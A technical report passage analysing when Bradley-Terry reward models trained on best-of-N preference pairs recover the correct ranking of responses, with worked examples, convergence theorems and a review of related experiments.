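The sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, and $\Delta_r$ is the margin that $r$ gives to a pair. The left side is the average squared error of the trained model's margins on test pairs. The other quantities are:

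- $\lambda$, the connectivity, which is the smallest ratio, over pairs of functions in the class, of their squared margin disagreement on training comparisons to that on test comparisons.
- $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$, the smallest curvature of the loss at any margin that the class allows.
- $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs on the training pairs.
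- $M_B=\log(1+e^{2B})$, the largest possible loss on one pair.
- $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference, over training comparisons, between the win probabilities under $r_{\text{ind}}$ and under $r_{\mathcal H}$.

The terms with $\mathfrak{R}_n$ and $n$ describe estimation error, and for ordinary classes they shrink as the dataset grows. The terms with $\varepsilon$ and $r_{\mathcal H}$ don't depend on the amount of data. Under realizability these terms are zero, and the bound reduces to the one underlying the accuracy theorem.

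The last term arises because the proof splits the error into the distance from $\hat r$ to $r_{\mathcal H}$ and the distance from $r_{\mathcal H}$ to $r_{\text{ind}}$. To bound the former, let $A^2$ be the average squared difference between the margins of $\hat r$ and $r_{\mathcal H}$ on training comparisons. The curvature of the loss implies that

$$\frac{c_B}{2}A^2\le(\text{excess loss of }\hat r)+\varepsilon A.$$

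The term $\varepsilon A$ bounds the first-order change in the loss from $r_{\mathcal H}$ to $\hat r$. Solving this inequality for $A$ gives the term $\varepsilon^2/c_B^2$, and dividing by $\lambda$ extends the result to test pairs.

In a convex class, the first-order change can't be negative, so the step that introduces $\varepsilon$ is unnecessary and its term drops out. The trained model then approaches the in-class minimizer as data accumulate, and only the last term remains. In a nonconvex class, two very different functions may have nearly the same loss, so some extra term is hard to avoid.

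For a linear class, whether the bound is useful therefore depends on the distance between the in-class minimizer and the induced reward. In the reversal example at N = 8, the last term is about 31 if all six pairs are equally common in the test. The proof for the realizable case uses Markov's inequality to get from squared error to accuracy. By that inequality, at most a share $31/k^2$ of test pairs can have an error of $k$ or more. Only pairs with an induced margin of at least $k$ and an error below $k$ are certain to keep their order. No value of $k$ guarantees an accuracy above zero here, although the fit ranks four of the six pairs correctly.

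At N = 4 the last term falls to 5.9, and the bound still guarantees nothing, even though the fit ranks all six pairs correctly. Although a small value would have been reassuring, a large one doesn't mean the ranking is wrong, because the bound measures error in the margins. A reward model can get the margins badly wrong and still rank every pair correctly. A developer can't easily calculate the term, because it requires the induced reward.

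### Preferences that no scores can fit

In the examples so far, some Bradley-Terry scores match the data exactly, but the class excludes them. For other data, no such scores exist. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three items A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People notice some differences more easily than others, so the log odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. The better item in each pair wins most comparisons, but no Bradley-Terry scores match these log odds, because they would require the log odds for A over C to be the sum of the other two, $6\varepsilon$.

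If the three pairs are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is small, the best scores are about $\frac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ for A, $\frac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B above A. The same happens at $\varepsilon=0.4$, where solving without the small-$\varepsilon$ approximation gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

With free scores and equally common pairs, the item with more total wins gets the higher score. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%, so B scores higher than A.

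Changing how often each pair is compared can repair this, but a larger hypothesis class can't, because the class already contains every possible set of scores. For small $\varepsilon$, the fit is a weighted least-squares approximation to the log odds, with each pair weighted by its frequency. In this example, A returns to the top if the pair A and B appears in the dataset more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

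Some evidence of such inconsistencies comes from human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The paper finds a cyclic pattern in these votes that is larger than sampling noise would explain. Best-vs-independent data can't have this pattern at the population level, because the log odds are always differences between log ratios. A wrong order there must come from the class or from too little data.

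Some inconsistencies leave the ranking unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues constructed synthetic data to study convergence to the projection when no scores fit the data exactly. They started from data that follow a Bradley-Terry model, chose cycles of three responses, and made each response win slightly more often against the next one in its cycle and slightly less often against the previous one. These changes cancel in each response's total wins, so the scores that minimize the loss stay the same.

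For example, if three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and every pair is equally common, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of comparisons between neighbors and 88% of those between the extremes. Shifting five percentage points around the cycle raises the first rate to 78% and lowers the second to 83%. The log odds are then 1.27 for each neighboring pair and 1.59 for the extremes. No scores can match these values, because the log odds for the extremes would have to be the sum of the other two, but the best-fitting scores are still 0, 1 and 2.

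The experiment used up to 20 such cycles per prompt, with validation and test sets of 2,048 comparisons each and five random seeds. The construction separates whether the model fits the preferences from whether it finds the right scores. Because the projection agrees with the original ranking by design, the experiment can test convergence but not how often a projection misranks responses.

### Richer classes

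When the class is too small to contain the induced reward, the natural fix is to enlarge it, which eventually works for a fixed list of responses. In the reversal example, we can add a feature that is 1 for c and 0 for the other responses. The score of c can then vary independently of the scores of a and b, and the class contains the induced reward at every N.

But enlarging the class can worsen the ranking even as it improves the fit, if the class still doesn't contain the target. For example, the multiples of the correctly ordered scores −1.07, −1.06, −1.00 and 0 form a class with one feature that rises with the latent reward, so the fit ranks all four responses correctly. Allowing both weights to vary lowers the minimum loss from about 0.180 to 0.178, but at N = 8 it introduces the reversal.

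Making the reward class more flexible by a fixed amount can also help only so much, as work on a related requirement shows. The requirement is that when everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should receive the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that Bradley-Terry fits meet this requirement when the reward function is unrestricted, but shows that linear fits can violate it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and, under suitable limits on the parameters, with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

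The construction for polynomials uses two groups of judges, one with two thirds of the votes and the other with one third. The groups disagree about every pair of responses except one, and the two responses in that pair have almost identical features. The remaining responses are placed so that the best polynomial of degree $k$ must be close to a particular linear function, which ranks the agreed pair in the opposite order from the judges. This takes $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

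The result shows that no single degree works for every dataset. However, for any finite set of responses with distinct features, a high enough degree can produce any scores. Large language models are far more flexible than the networks in the proof, but they also have to handle far more responses.

A more flexible class can also require more data. Pukdee and colleagues note that connectivity cannot rise when the class grows, because it is a minimum over pairs of functions in the class. More flexible classes also tend to have higher Rademacher complexity. By enlarging the class, a developer may therefore replace an error that no amount of data can remove with one that would take an impractical amount of data to remove.

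Another option is to change which responses are compared. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear fits respect unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. The fits can still violate majority preferences. Best-of-N selection moves the data away from these conditions. In the reversal example, the best response appears in 63% of the pairs at N = 2 and 93% at N = 8.

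### Objectives that ask only for the correct order

If only order matters, the loss could measure it directly as the share of training pairs in which the rejected response gets the higher score. For any two responses in best-vs-independent data, the better one is preferred in most of the pairs that compare them, so a correctly ordered function minimizes this share. The class then needs to contain only some correctly ordered function, which is a much weaker assumption than containing the induced reward.

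Minimizing the number of misordered pairs is computationally hard in general, even for linear classes. Moving the weights slightly usually leaves that number unchanged, so an optimizer has no gradient to follow.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) make order consistency the goal. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response was chosen or rejected, and using its score as the reward. They argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing transformation. This is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not in general for reinforcement learning.

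The classifier substitute also requires realizability. For long texts, where duplicates are negligible, its ideal score on best-vs-independent data is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a response is chosen to the probability that it is rejected, which is again the induced reward. On the reversal example at N = 8, a logistic classifier with an intercept and the same two features scores a at −2.24 and b at −2.77, so it also wrongly ranks a above b. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, but changing the loss can't guarantee the correct order if the new loss's minimizer lies outside the class.

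Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the model agrees with nearly all the labels. With all three tolerance parameters at 0.05, for instance, a model ranks at least 70% of pairs correctly if it agrees with 99.75% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97% of the time on 95% of the pairs. In the three-response example with N = 2, even a perfect ranking agrees with the labels on only 72% of best-vs-independent pairs, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

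A more direct method imposes the order as a constraint. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, require the preferred response in every unanimous or majority pair to score higher by at least a margin $\eta$. If no linear reward satisfies these constraints, the method allows a correction to each response's score and uses a linear program to find the smallest total correction. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of the majority constraints but keeps the unanimous ones.

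This works well on the reversal example. With weights limited to between −1 and 1, no corrections are needed for any $\eta$ up to 0.037. At that limit the weights are (1, 0.963), and the ranking is correct. The method works because it treats the rare pair of a and b the same as the common pairs that contain d.

The method is less suited to scoring new text because its corrections apply only to the listed responses. Only the linear part can score an unseen response, and that part may still violate some of the constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a version that balances the size of the corrections against the linear part's errors. On a dataset of human deliberation, this version produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. The method also requires data on which response the majority prefers in each pair, but most preference datasets contain each pair of texts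 only once.

### Estimating the preferences first

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) postpones the step from preferences to scores, to avoid the bias that arises when a parametric family of score functions is too small. The method first estimates the probability that each item beats each other item, using any machine-learning method, and then calculates a ranking score from these probabilities, such as the average win rate. A correction based on the observed labels reduces the bias from errors in the estimated probabilities and allows valid confidence intervals.

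With accurate probabilities, this would solve the reversal example. At N = 8, the average win rates of a, b, c and d against the other three are 0.1%, 35%, 69% and 97%. It would also work for all best-vs-independent data, because under an exact Bradley-Terry model a higher score means a higher win rate against every opponent. It would not solve the attention example, because B has a higher average win rate than A there.

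The method ranks a fixed set of items, such as the language models on a leaderboard, where each item appears in many comparisons. But a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. To use estimated preferences for such responses, a developer would need a model that takes two texts and predicts the winner. This model need not assign a single score to each text, but it has its own hypothesis class and can still predict the wrong winner if that class is too small.

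## Pairs taken from the same candidate set

Most developers build best-vs-random or best-vs-worst pairs, and the formulas for the induced reward don't cover either kind. In both, the chosen response has already ranked above the rejected one in the same candidate set, so the better response wins every pair. A Bradley-Terry fit can measure how far apart two responses are only if the worse one sometimes wins.

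### Why the loss has no minimum

The margin that minimizes the loss is the log odds of the better response's win rate, so it is infinite when the better response always wins. The loss on a pair falls from 0.0067 when the better response's reward is five points higher to 0.000045 when it is ten points higher, but it never reaches zero.

Pukdee and colleagues show that for any hypothesis class, both constructions minimize

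$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)\right].$$

Methods of choosing pairs from the same candidate set differ only in how often they compare each pair of responses. If the reward class contains a correctly ordered function and all its multiples, larger multiples bring the loss closer to zero without reaching it. No function minimizes the loss, so there is no induced reward to recover.

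Statisticians know this problem from sports rankings. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe Ford's 1957 result that finite estimates exist for every team exactly when the teams cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every game against the other. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, restate this condition for a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A path of arrows must lead from every object to every other. Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst data fail this condition because the best response never loses, so no arrow leads to it.

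Butler and Whelan call the extreme case complete separation. The fitted probability of every observed result is then 1, and only the order of the scores is meaningful.

Unlimited best-vs-independent data satisfy Ford's condition because any response can beat any other, but a finite dataset may not satisfy it. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that a connected set of comparisons is not enough for finite estimates to exist. An earlier guarantee that they extend requires many comparisons and a small spread of true scores, but in best-of-N data the spread grows with N. In the example with three equally common responses, response a is chosen in only one of every 6,561 best-vs-independent pairs at N = 8. A dataset of 1,000 pairs therefore has an 86% chance of containing no win for a, in which case its unrestricted loss has no minimum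 either.

A class without any correctly ordered function can still have a finite minimizer. One example is the class of multiples of the scores 0, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, which wrongly put b above c. With best-vs-random pairs and N = 2, the loss is smallest when these scores are multiplied by 0.76, because a larger multiple would add more loss on pairs of b and c than it would remove on the other pairs.

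Data without upsets are no less informative about order. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much a policy can gain from M comparisons when the responses' true rewards are normally distributed. They prove the same upper limit on the gain for a perfect judge and a noisy Bradley-Terry judge. One of their constructions compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, so a million comparisons by a perfect judge reveal the complete order of 1,414 responses. The difficulty with separable data is turning an order into scores.

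### What determines the scores instead

Larger margins always fit the data better, so something other than the data has to stop their growth, such as a limit on the scores, a penalty on large values or the end of training. Each can produce different scores from the same pairs.

If nothing limits the scores and training continues long enough, the learned order will be correct as long as the class contains a correctly ordered function and has room to scale it up. This condition is fairly weak, since the class does not need to contain the induced reward of any construction. A tied or misordered pair that makes up a share $M$ of the data adds at least $M\log 2$ to the average loss. Once the average loss is below that amount for the rarest pair, every pair in the data must be in the correct order.

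*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows which scores gradient descent approaches in a linear class. The weights keep growing, but their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for a given length of the weight vector. For a, b and c with freely chosen scores, that direction is −1, 0 and 1. It depends on which pairs occur and not on how often, so N and the base distribution don't affect it. Convergence is very slow, so a real training run stops long before the limit.

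Taking both responses from the same candidate set can correct the ranking in the earlier four-response example, where a linear class trained on best-vs-independent data at N = 8 ranked the worst response, a, above b and c. With best-vs-random pairs and unlimited weights, gradient descent approaches the direction (27, 26), which ranks all four responses correctly. But if each weight is capped at 10, the loss is smallest at (9.58, 10), which again ranks a above b. The order becomes fully correct only when the cap reaches about 39.

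A penalty on large scores also favors some responses over others. Suppose the worst response a, the middle response b and the best response c have base probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, N = 4, and the developer adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the best-vs-random loss. The fitted scores are −0.56 for a, −0.67 for b and 1.23 for c. b loses to c in about 80% of the pairs, which pushes its score down, while a appears so rarely that the penalty keeps its score closer to zero. As a result, a ranks above b, although b beats a whenever the data compare them. A weak enough penalty would restore the correct order.

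Other work on reward models adds regularization for the same basic reason. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) considers ratings that also record how strongly an annotator prefers a response. It learns the rewards and the thresholds between rating levels together, and proves that without regularization the problem has no finite optimum. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training, and adds a term that guarantees a finite optimum. Probabilities below 1 are more realistic for a human annotator who sometimes errs, but 1 is correct for the perfect judge assumed here, so the resulting margins come from the penalty.

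### Two convergence theorems

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the class is convex and that every score lies between $-B$ and $B$. They then compare the minimizers for pairs from the same candidate set with those for independent pairs.

Write $s_{\text{BR}}$, $s_{\text{BI}}$, $s_{\text{BW}}$ and $s_{\text{BWI}}$ for the in-class minimizers under best-vs-random, best-vs-independent, best-vs-worst and best-vs-worst-independent data. For every N ≥ 2, the theorems give

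$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{BR}}\big[(\Delta_{s_{\text{BR}}}-\Delta_{s_{\text{BI}}})^2\big]\le\frac{K}{N-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{BW}}\big[(\Delta_{s_{\text{BW}}}-\Delta_{s_{\text{BWI}}})^2\big]\le K'\rho^N,$$

where $\rho<1$ and the constants $K$ and $K'$ do not depend on N. The averages run over the training pairs of the construction named in the subscript. Because the left sides are squared, the guaranteed size of a typical margin difference for best-vs-random shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N-1}$.

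The proof first shows that the two kinds of data are similar. To get a best-vs-random pair with $y$ chosen and a worse response $y'$ rejected, one of the N candidates must be $y'$ and the best of the other N − 1 must be $y$. Before the developer discards identical pairs, this has probability

$$\frac{N}{N-1}\,P_{\text{base}}(y')\,P_{\text{BoN},N-1}(y),$$

where $P_{\text{BoN},N-1}$ is the distribution of the best of N − 1 draws. The corresponding best-vs-independent probability is $P_{\text{base}}(y')\,P_{\text{BoN}}(y)$, and only the independent data contain wrong-order pairs. Pukdee and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that it is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For long texts, where repeats are negligible, a direct calculation gives exactly $1/(N+1)$, which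 is also the share of best-vs-independent pairs in the wrong order.

The scores are bounded, so the loss on one pair is at most $M_B$, the constant from the earlier error bound. If the total variation distance between the two data distributions is $T$, the average loss of any function in the class differs between them by at most $2M_BT$. So $s_{\text{BI}}$ does nearly as well as $s_{\text{BR}}$ on best-vs-random data, with an average loss at most $4M_BT$ higher.

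As in that error bound, a small excess loss then implies a small difference in margins, because of convexity and the minimum curvature $c_B$. The average squared difference is at most $8M_BT/c_B$.

The argument for best-vs-worst is the same except for the first step. With enough candidates, the set almost always contains both the best and the worst possible response, so both kinds of data consist almost entirely of that one pair. In the proof, $\rho$ is one minus the base probability of the rarer of the two. With three equally common responses, $\rho$ is 2/3.

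For real text, the second theorem is much weaker than its exponential rate suggests. If the best possible response has a base probability of $10^{-50}$, $\rho^N$ stays close to 1 until N is around $10^{50}$. The two kinds of data still become similar as N grows, because the best and the worst of many draws are nearly independent. But without repeats, the total variation distance between them shrinks as about 0.27/N for large N, not exponentially.

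The constants are also large. For long texts, the best-vs-random bound is about $162/(N+1)$ when $B=1$. The average squared difference between two functions in that class can't exceed 16, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches 10. When $B=5$, it is uninformative until N is above 4,400. Actual differences can be far smaller than the bound, so the theorem is best used to establish convergence for a fixed class, not to choose N.

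### What the theorems imply about the ranking

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that the practical constructions approximately recover the judge's ranking. They argue that the margins approach those of the independent versions, whose induced rewards rank every pair correctly, and that a margin's sign determines the order. They add that the Bradley-Terry model becomes more reasonable for these data as N grows.

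If the class contains the induced reward for the N in use, this reasoning is sound for every pair whose induced margin exceeds the error. It also explains why a developer might expect best-vs-random data to behave much like best-vs-independent data.

This is difficult because the proof compares two members of $\mathcal{H}$. Pukdee and colleagues use the same symbol for the best-vs-independent minimizer within the class and for the unrestricted induced reward, but only the unrestricted reward is known to preserve the order. The two agree under realizability. For a fixed $B$, however, the induced margins eventually become larger than the class allows, so realizability fails in the limit that the theorems describe. The practical fit then approaches a minimizer within the class that may tie or reverse responses.

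The theorem would be false if the unrestricted induced reward replaced the in-class minimizer. In the three-response example with scores between −1 and 1, the average squared difference between the best-vs-random fit and the induced reward is 0.13 at N = 2 and about 24 at N = 8.

If $B$ grows with $N$ just enough to keep the induced reward in the class, the factor $1/c_B$ grows roughly like $3^N$ in this example, much faster than the $N - 1$ that divides it. The bound therefore does not imply that the fit approaches the induced reward as $N$ grows, even though the class always contains that reward. The growth of $1/c_B$ is also why increasing $B$ weakens the accuracy theorem.

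The averages in the theorems also depend on which pairs the training data contain. Both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the base distribution only if all N candidates do, which happens in 1 in 16 pairs at N = 4 and 1 in 256 at N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues describe the best-vs-independent comparisons as approaching a star, in which every response is compared with the best one. Best-vs-random comparisons also approach this star.

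A star still provides some indirect control. If the errors in c's margins over a and b are both small, so is the error in b's margin over a, because that margin is the difference between the other two. This guarantees that the order of a and b is preserved only if the in-class minimizer's rewards for them are clearly separated.

Best-vs-worst data lack even this indirect control, because as $N$ grows, nearly every pair compares the same two responses, the best and the worst. Any other response can appear in a pair only if the best or the worst is missing from the candidate set, which happens with probability at most $2\rho^N$. Dividing the theorem's bound of $K'\rho^N$ by this probability leaves at least $K'/2$, so the guarantee for the middle responses does not improve as $N$ grows.

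### Best-vs-random pairs with limited scores

The three-response example illustrates the problem. The numbers below are this report's own calculation, based on the pair probabilities that Pukdee and colleagues derive. The three responses are equally common, and the class contains every assignment of scores between −1 and 1.

Response c never loses and a never wins, so the fit gives them scores of 1 and −1. Only the score of b remains. Its wins over a push it up, and its losses to c push it down. The ratio of losses to wins is

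$$\frac{3^{N-1}-2^{N-1}}{2^{N-1}-1},$$

which is 1 at N = 2, 2.7 at N = 4 and 16.2 at N = 8. At a tie between a and b, another win over a pulls b up with a force of 1/2, while another loss to c pushes it down with a force of $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12. The tie is therefore optimal once there are at least 4.19 losses for every win.

| N | Share of pairs that compare a and b | Fitted margin of b over a | Average squared difference from the best-vs-independent fit |
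|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 23.1% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 15.6% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 6.8% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

The tie appears at N = 5, where the ratio is 65 to 15, or 4.33, and it remains for every larger N. Best-vs-independent pairs reach the same tie at N = 7. From N = 7 on, the two fits are identical, so the theorem's distance is zero, even though neither fit separates a from b and every comparison between them in the data favors b.

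A somewhat wider range of scores would prevent the tie. Response b stays above a whenever

$$e^{2B}>2\cdot\frac{3^{N-1}-2^{N-1}}{2^{N-1}-1}-1.$$

At N = 8 this requires a range $2B$ of just over 3.45, compared with the 8.75 needed to contain the best-vs-independent reward. For large N, each extra candidate adds about 0.41 to the first requirement and 1.10 to the second. Recovering the order therefore requires a much smaller range here than realizability does, but any fixed range eventually becomes too small as N grows.

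If N stays fixed while the range grows, b moves towards the midpoint between a and c, relative to the total range. If the range stays fixed while N grows, b ends up tied with a.

### Best-vs-worst pairs with limited scores

Best-vs-worst pairs treat the two ends of the ranking alike. Of every $3^N-3$ pairs in the same example, $2^N-2$ compare a with b, the same number compare b with c, and the rest compare a with c. The comparisons with a and c push b's score up and down equally, so it is 0 at every N. The best-vs-worst-independent fit in this class is also −1, 0 and 1, and the theorem's distance is zero for a correct ranking.

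Placing b correctly depends on a small part of the data. At N = 8, 92% of the pairs compare a with c, while only 3.9% compare a with b and 3.9% compare b with c. At N = 16, each of these two smaller shares falls to 0.15%, so a dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a one in five chance of containing no comparison between a and b. If such a dataset does contain a comparison between b and c, the fit ties b with a.

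With unlimited data, b stays between a and c only because a and c are equally common. If a and b each have a base probability of 30% and c has 40%, the ratio of b–c comparisons to a–b comparisons grows with N. It is 4.0 at N = 9 and 4.7 at N = 10, so b ties with a from N = 10. If a were more common than c instead, b would eventually tie with c.

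## What the experiments show

Pukdee and colleagues tested how N affects a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks the same way as the judge. On both synthetic data and real text, a larger N helped when there were few training pairs. With many pairs the advantage disappeared, and on the synthetic data a larger N was clearly worse. None of the experiments directly varied whether the hypothesis class contains the induced reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about realizability.

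### Synthetic data with a known judge

The synthetic experiment uses 16 items, each a random vector of 128 numbers, as both prompts and responses. A fixed two-layer network turns each item into eight numbers, and the latent reward is the cosine similarity between its outputs for the prompt and the response. The base distribution is uniform, the training pairs are best-vs-independent, and the test weights all pairs of responses equally. The reported accuracies are averages over 20 random seeds.

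With few pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy, but the best N fell as the dataset grew. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value. At 131,072 pairs, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at N = 8 to connectivity, which fell as N rose.

The pair counts make their explanation plausible. At N = 8, only about 240 of the 131,072 pairs compare two responses from the worse half of a prompt's 16, against about 15,300 at N = 2. The 16 prompts have 448 possible comparisons of this kind, which make up 23% of the test, and most of them never appear in the N = 8 data.

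An earlier experiment shows that poor connectivity can hurt accuracy even under realizability. Pukdee and colleagues used the same kind of network but built the pairs so that the induced reward equals the latent reward, which the class contains. They varied how often the rejected responses had low or high scores, and both extremes reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

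### A second explanation for the loss at N = 8

In the best-of-N experiment, the induced reward is probably outside the class. Its range is already too large for plain cosine similarities at N = 2, and it grows to $\log(16^8-15^8)$, or about 21.3, at N = 8. The appendix doesn't specify the scale of the trained network's scores, but the functions in this class are plain cosine similarities in the earlier paper's connectivity calculation.

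The results below show how much this could reduce accuracy if the class contains every assignment of scores between −1 and 1 and the number of pairs is unlimited. They were calculated directly by minimizing the best-vs-independent loss for one prompt and do not come from the paper.

| N | Range of the induced reward | Responses tied at the top | Responses tied at the bottom | Share of the 120 response pairs that are tied |
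|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3 | 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 21.3 | 3 | 10 | 40% |

Guessing on the tied pairs would give an accuracy of 98% at N = 2 and 80% at N = 8. These figures show that a limited range alone could cause a loss of accuracy as large as the observed one. They are not predictions, because a trained network rarely produces exact ties and has less freedom than this class.

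More data should eventually close the gap between N = 2 and N = 8 if it comes from scarce comparisons, but not if it comes from a limited class. The gap remained at the largest sample size, 131,072 pairs, but that dataset is still small for telling the two explanations apart because it included only about 240 pairs from the worse half.

Cosine similarity is also limited by its symmetry, which a larger scale would not change. Item A gets the same score as a response to B as B gets as a response to A. With a uniform base distribution, the induced reward depends only on a response's rank, so a class of scaled cosine similarities can contain that reward only if B's rank among the responses to A always equals A's rank among the responses to B. This fails whenever B is the closest item to A but C is closer to B than A is, which is almost certain to happen somewhere among 16 random items.

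That kind of failure may be harmless. In another experiment from the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with equally spaced ones in the same order, from −0.875 to 1. The new scores are within the range of a cosine similarity but generally violate its symmetry. Training on data generated from them still gave higher accuracy than training on data from the original scores, which the class contains, evidently because wider gaps between closely ranked responses mattered more than an exact fit. The advantage was largest with few pairs.

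### How to separate the two explanations

A researcher could keep N = 8 and the same 131,072 pairs, and enlarge the class until it contains the induced reward. They could first multiply the cosine similarity by a learned scale, which removes the limit on the range. They could then use separate networks for prompts and responses, and score each pair by the dot product of the two output vectors, each with at least 16 entries. With wide enough networks, this class can express any table of scores for the 16 prompts and 16 responses, including the induced reward at every N. A large rise in accuracy would suggest that the original class was limiting accuracy.

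If accuracy stayed flat with a larger class of reward functions, the result would be harder to interpret, because a larger class can also increase estimation error. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared a trained head on a frozen language model with a fully trained model, each trained on 8,000 pairs. Full training raised accuracy from 62.2% to 66.1% on data like the training data, but lowered it from 68.8% to 65.1% on a different benchmark, HHH Alignment.

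The synthetic setting has only 3,840 possible combinations of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, each with a known probability. The researcher can therefore avoid this problem by minimizing the exact expected loss instead of drawing pairs. Once the optimizer has converged, any remaining ranking errors must come from the class of reward functions. Convergence could be slow at N = 8, where the worst response is chosen less than once in four billion draws.

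*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* reports the nearest existing test on language models. It proposes AuxDPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) that keeps the dataset fixed and adds a free variable to the score of each training response, so that the scores can move outside the class that the language model defines. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with ordinary DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. This suggests that a limited class can hurt performance in practice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realizability, because AuxDPO also adds a penalty that steers the free variables, and MMLU-Pro measures answers rather than the ranking of responses.

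### Reward models for real text

For the UltraFeedback experiment, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge. They built best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs and trained a linear head on a frozen copy of the same Llama model. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with labels based on the judge's scores.

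Larger N again helped when there were few pairs. A dataset of 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. Best-vs-worst pairs did better than best-vs-random pairs in small datasets and about as well in large ones. The broad pattern also held for responses from Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models, though results varied more between runs when the dataset was small.

This time small N caught up with large N but never overtook it, even though connectivity again fell as N rose. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible responses. That may be right, but the experiment also used a different class and pairs from the same candidate set, so we can't tell which change removed the crossover.

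The missing crossover also does not show that the linear class is adequate. For pairs from the same candidate set, the class is adequate if it contains a function that ranks responses correctly. With 4,096 weights and 2,048 pairs, some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly unless the feature differences happen to be linearly dependent. A perfect fit to so few pairs would therefore be little evidence that any weights can rank all responses correctly.

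### Reshaping the base distribution

Pukdee and colleagues also tested their prediction that more between mass (the share of draws that rank between two responses) widens margins and so raises accuracy. They made responses in one 30-percentile band of the judge's scores more or less common, with the band centered at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 85th percentile. They accepted each draw outright with probability 20%, and otherwise only if it fell inside the band (to make the band more common) or outside it (to make it rarer). This changed the band's share from 30% to 68% or 8%, respectively. For each setting, they built 512 best-vs-random pairs at N = 4 and averaged the results over 10 seeds.

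On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, making the lowest band more common gave the clearest gain in accuracy. Making that band rarer reduced accuracy, and making the highest band more common reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues take this as support for their prediction, since extra mediocre responses should help distinguish harmful responses from acceptable ones.

The formula for the induced reward suggests the opposite. For long texts, the best-vs-independent margin is $N-1$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two percentiles. If the lowest band becomes more common, two responses at the 10th and 50th percentiles move to the 23rd and 77th. The mass between them rises from 40% to 55%, but the ratio of their percentiles falls from 5 to 3.4, and the margin at N = 4 falls from 4.8 to 3.7. In this approximation, adding mass to the lowest band cannot widen any margin,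 and the two changes that reduced accuracy leave every margin at least as wide as before.

The gain on safety data is more likely to have come from having more of the relevant comparisons in the training data than from wider margins. Both responses come from the lowest band in 0.8% of the original pairs and 22% of the reshaped ones, or about 4 and 111 pairs out of 512. If the class of reward functions is too small to fit every comparison, these frequencies also affect the learned ranking.

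For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each test pair consists of a random correct answer and the incorrect answer that the judge scored highest. The judge often scored wrong answers above correct ones, so Pukdee and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least two points higher. Making the middle score band rarer improved accuracy, and making the highest band more common reduced it. They explain that the language model already produced mostly strong answers, scoring around 25, while the rejected test answers averaged about 15.

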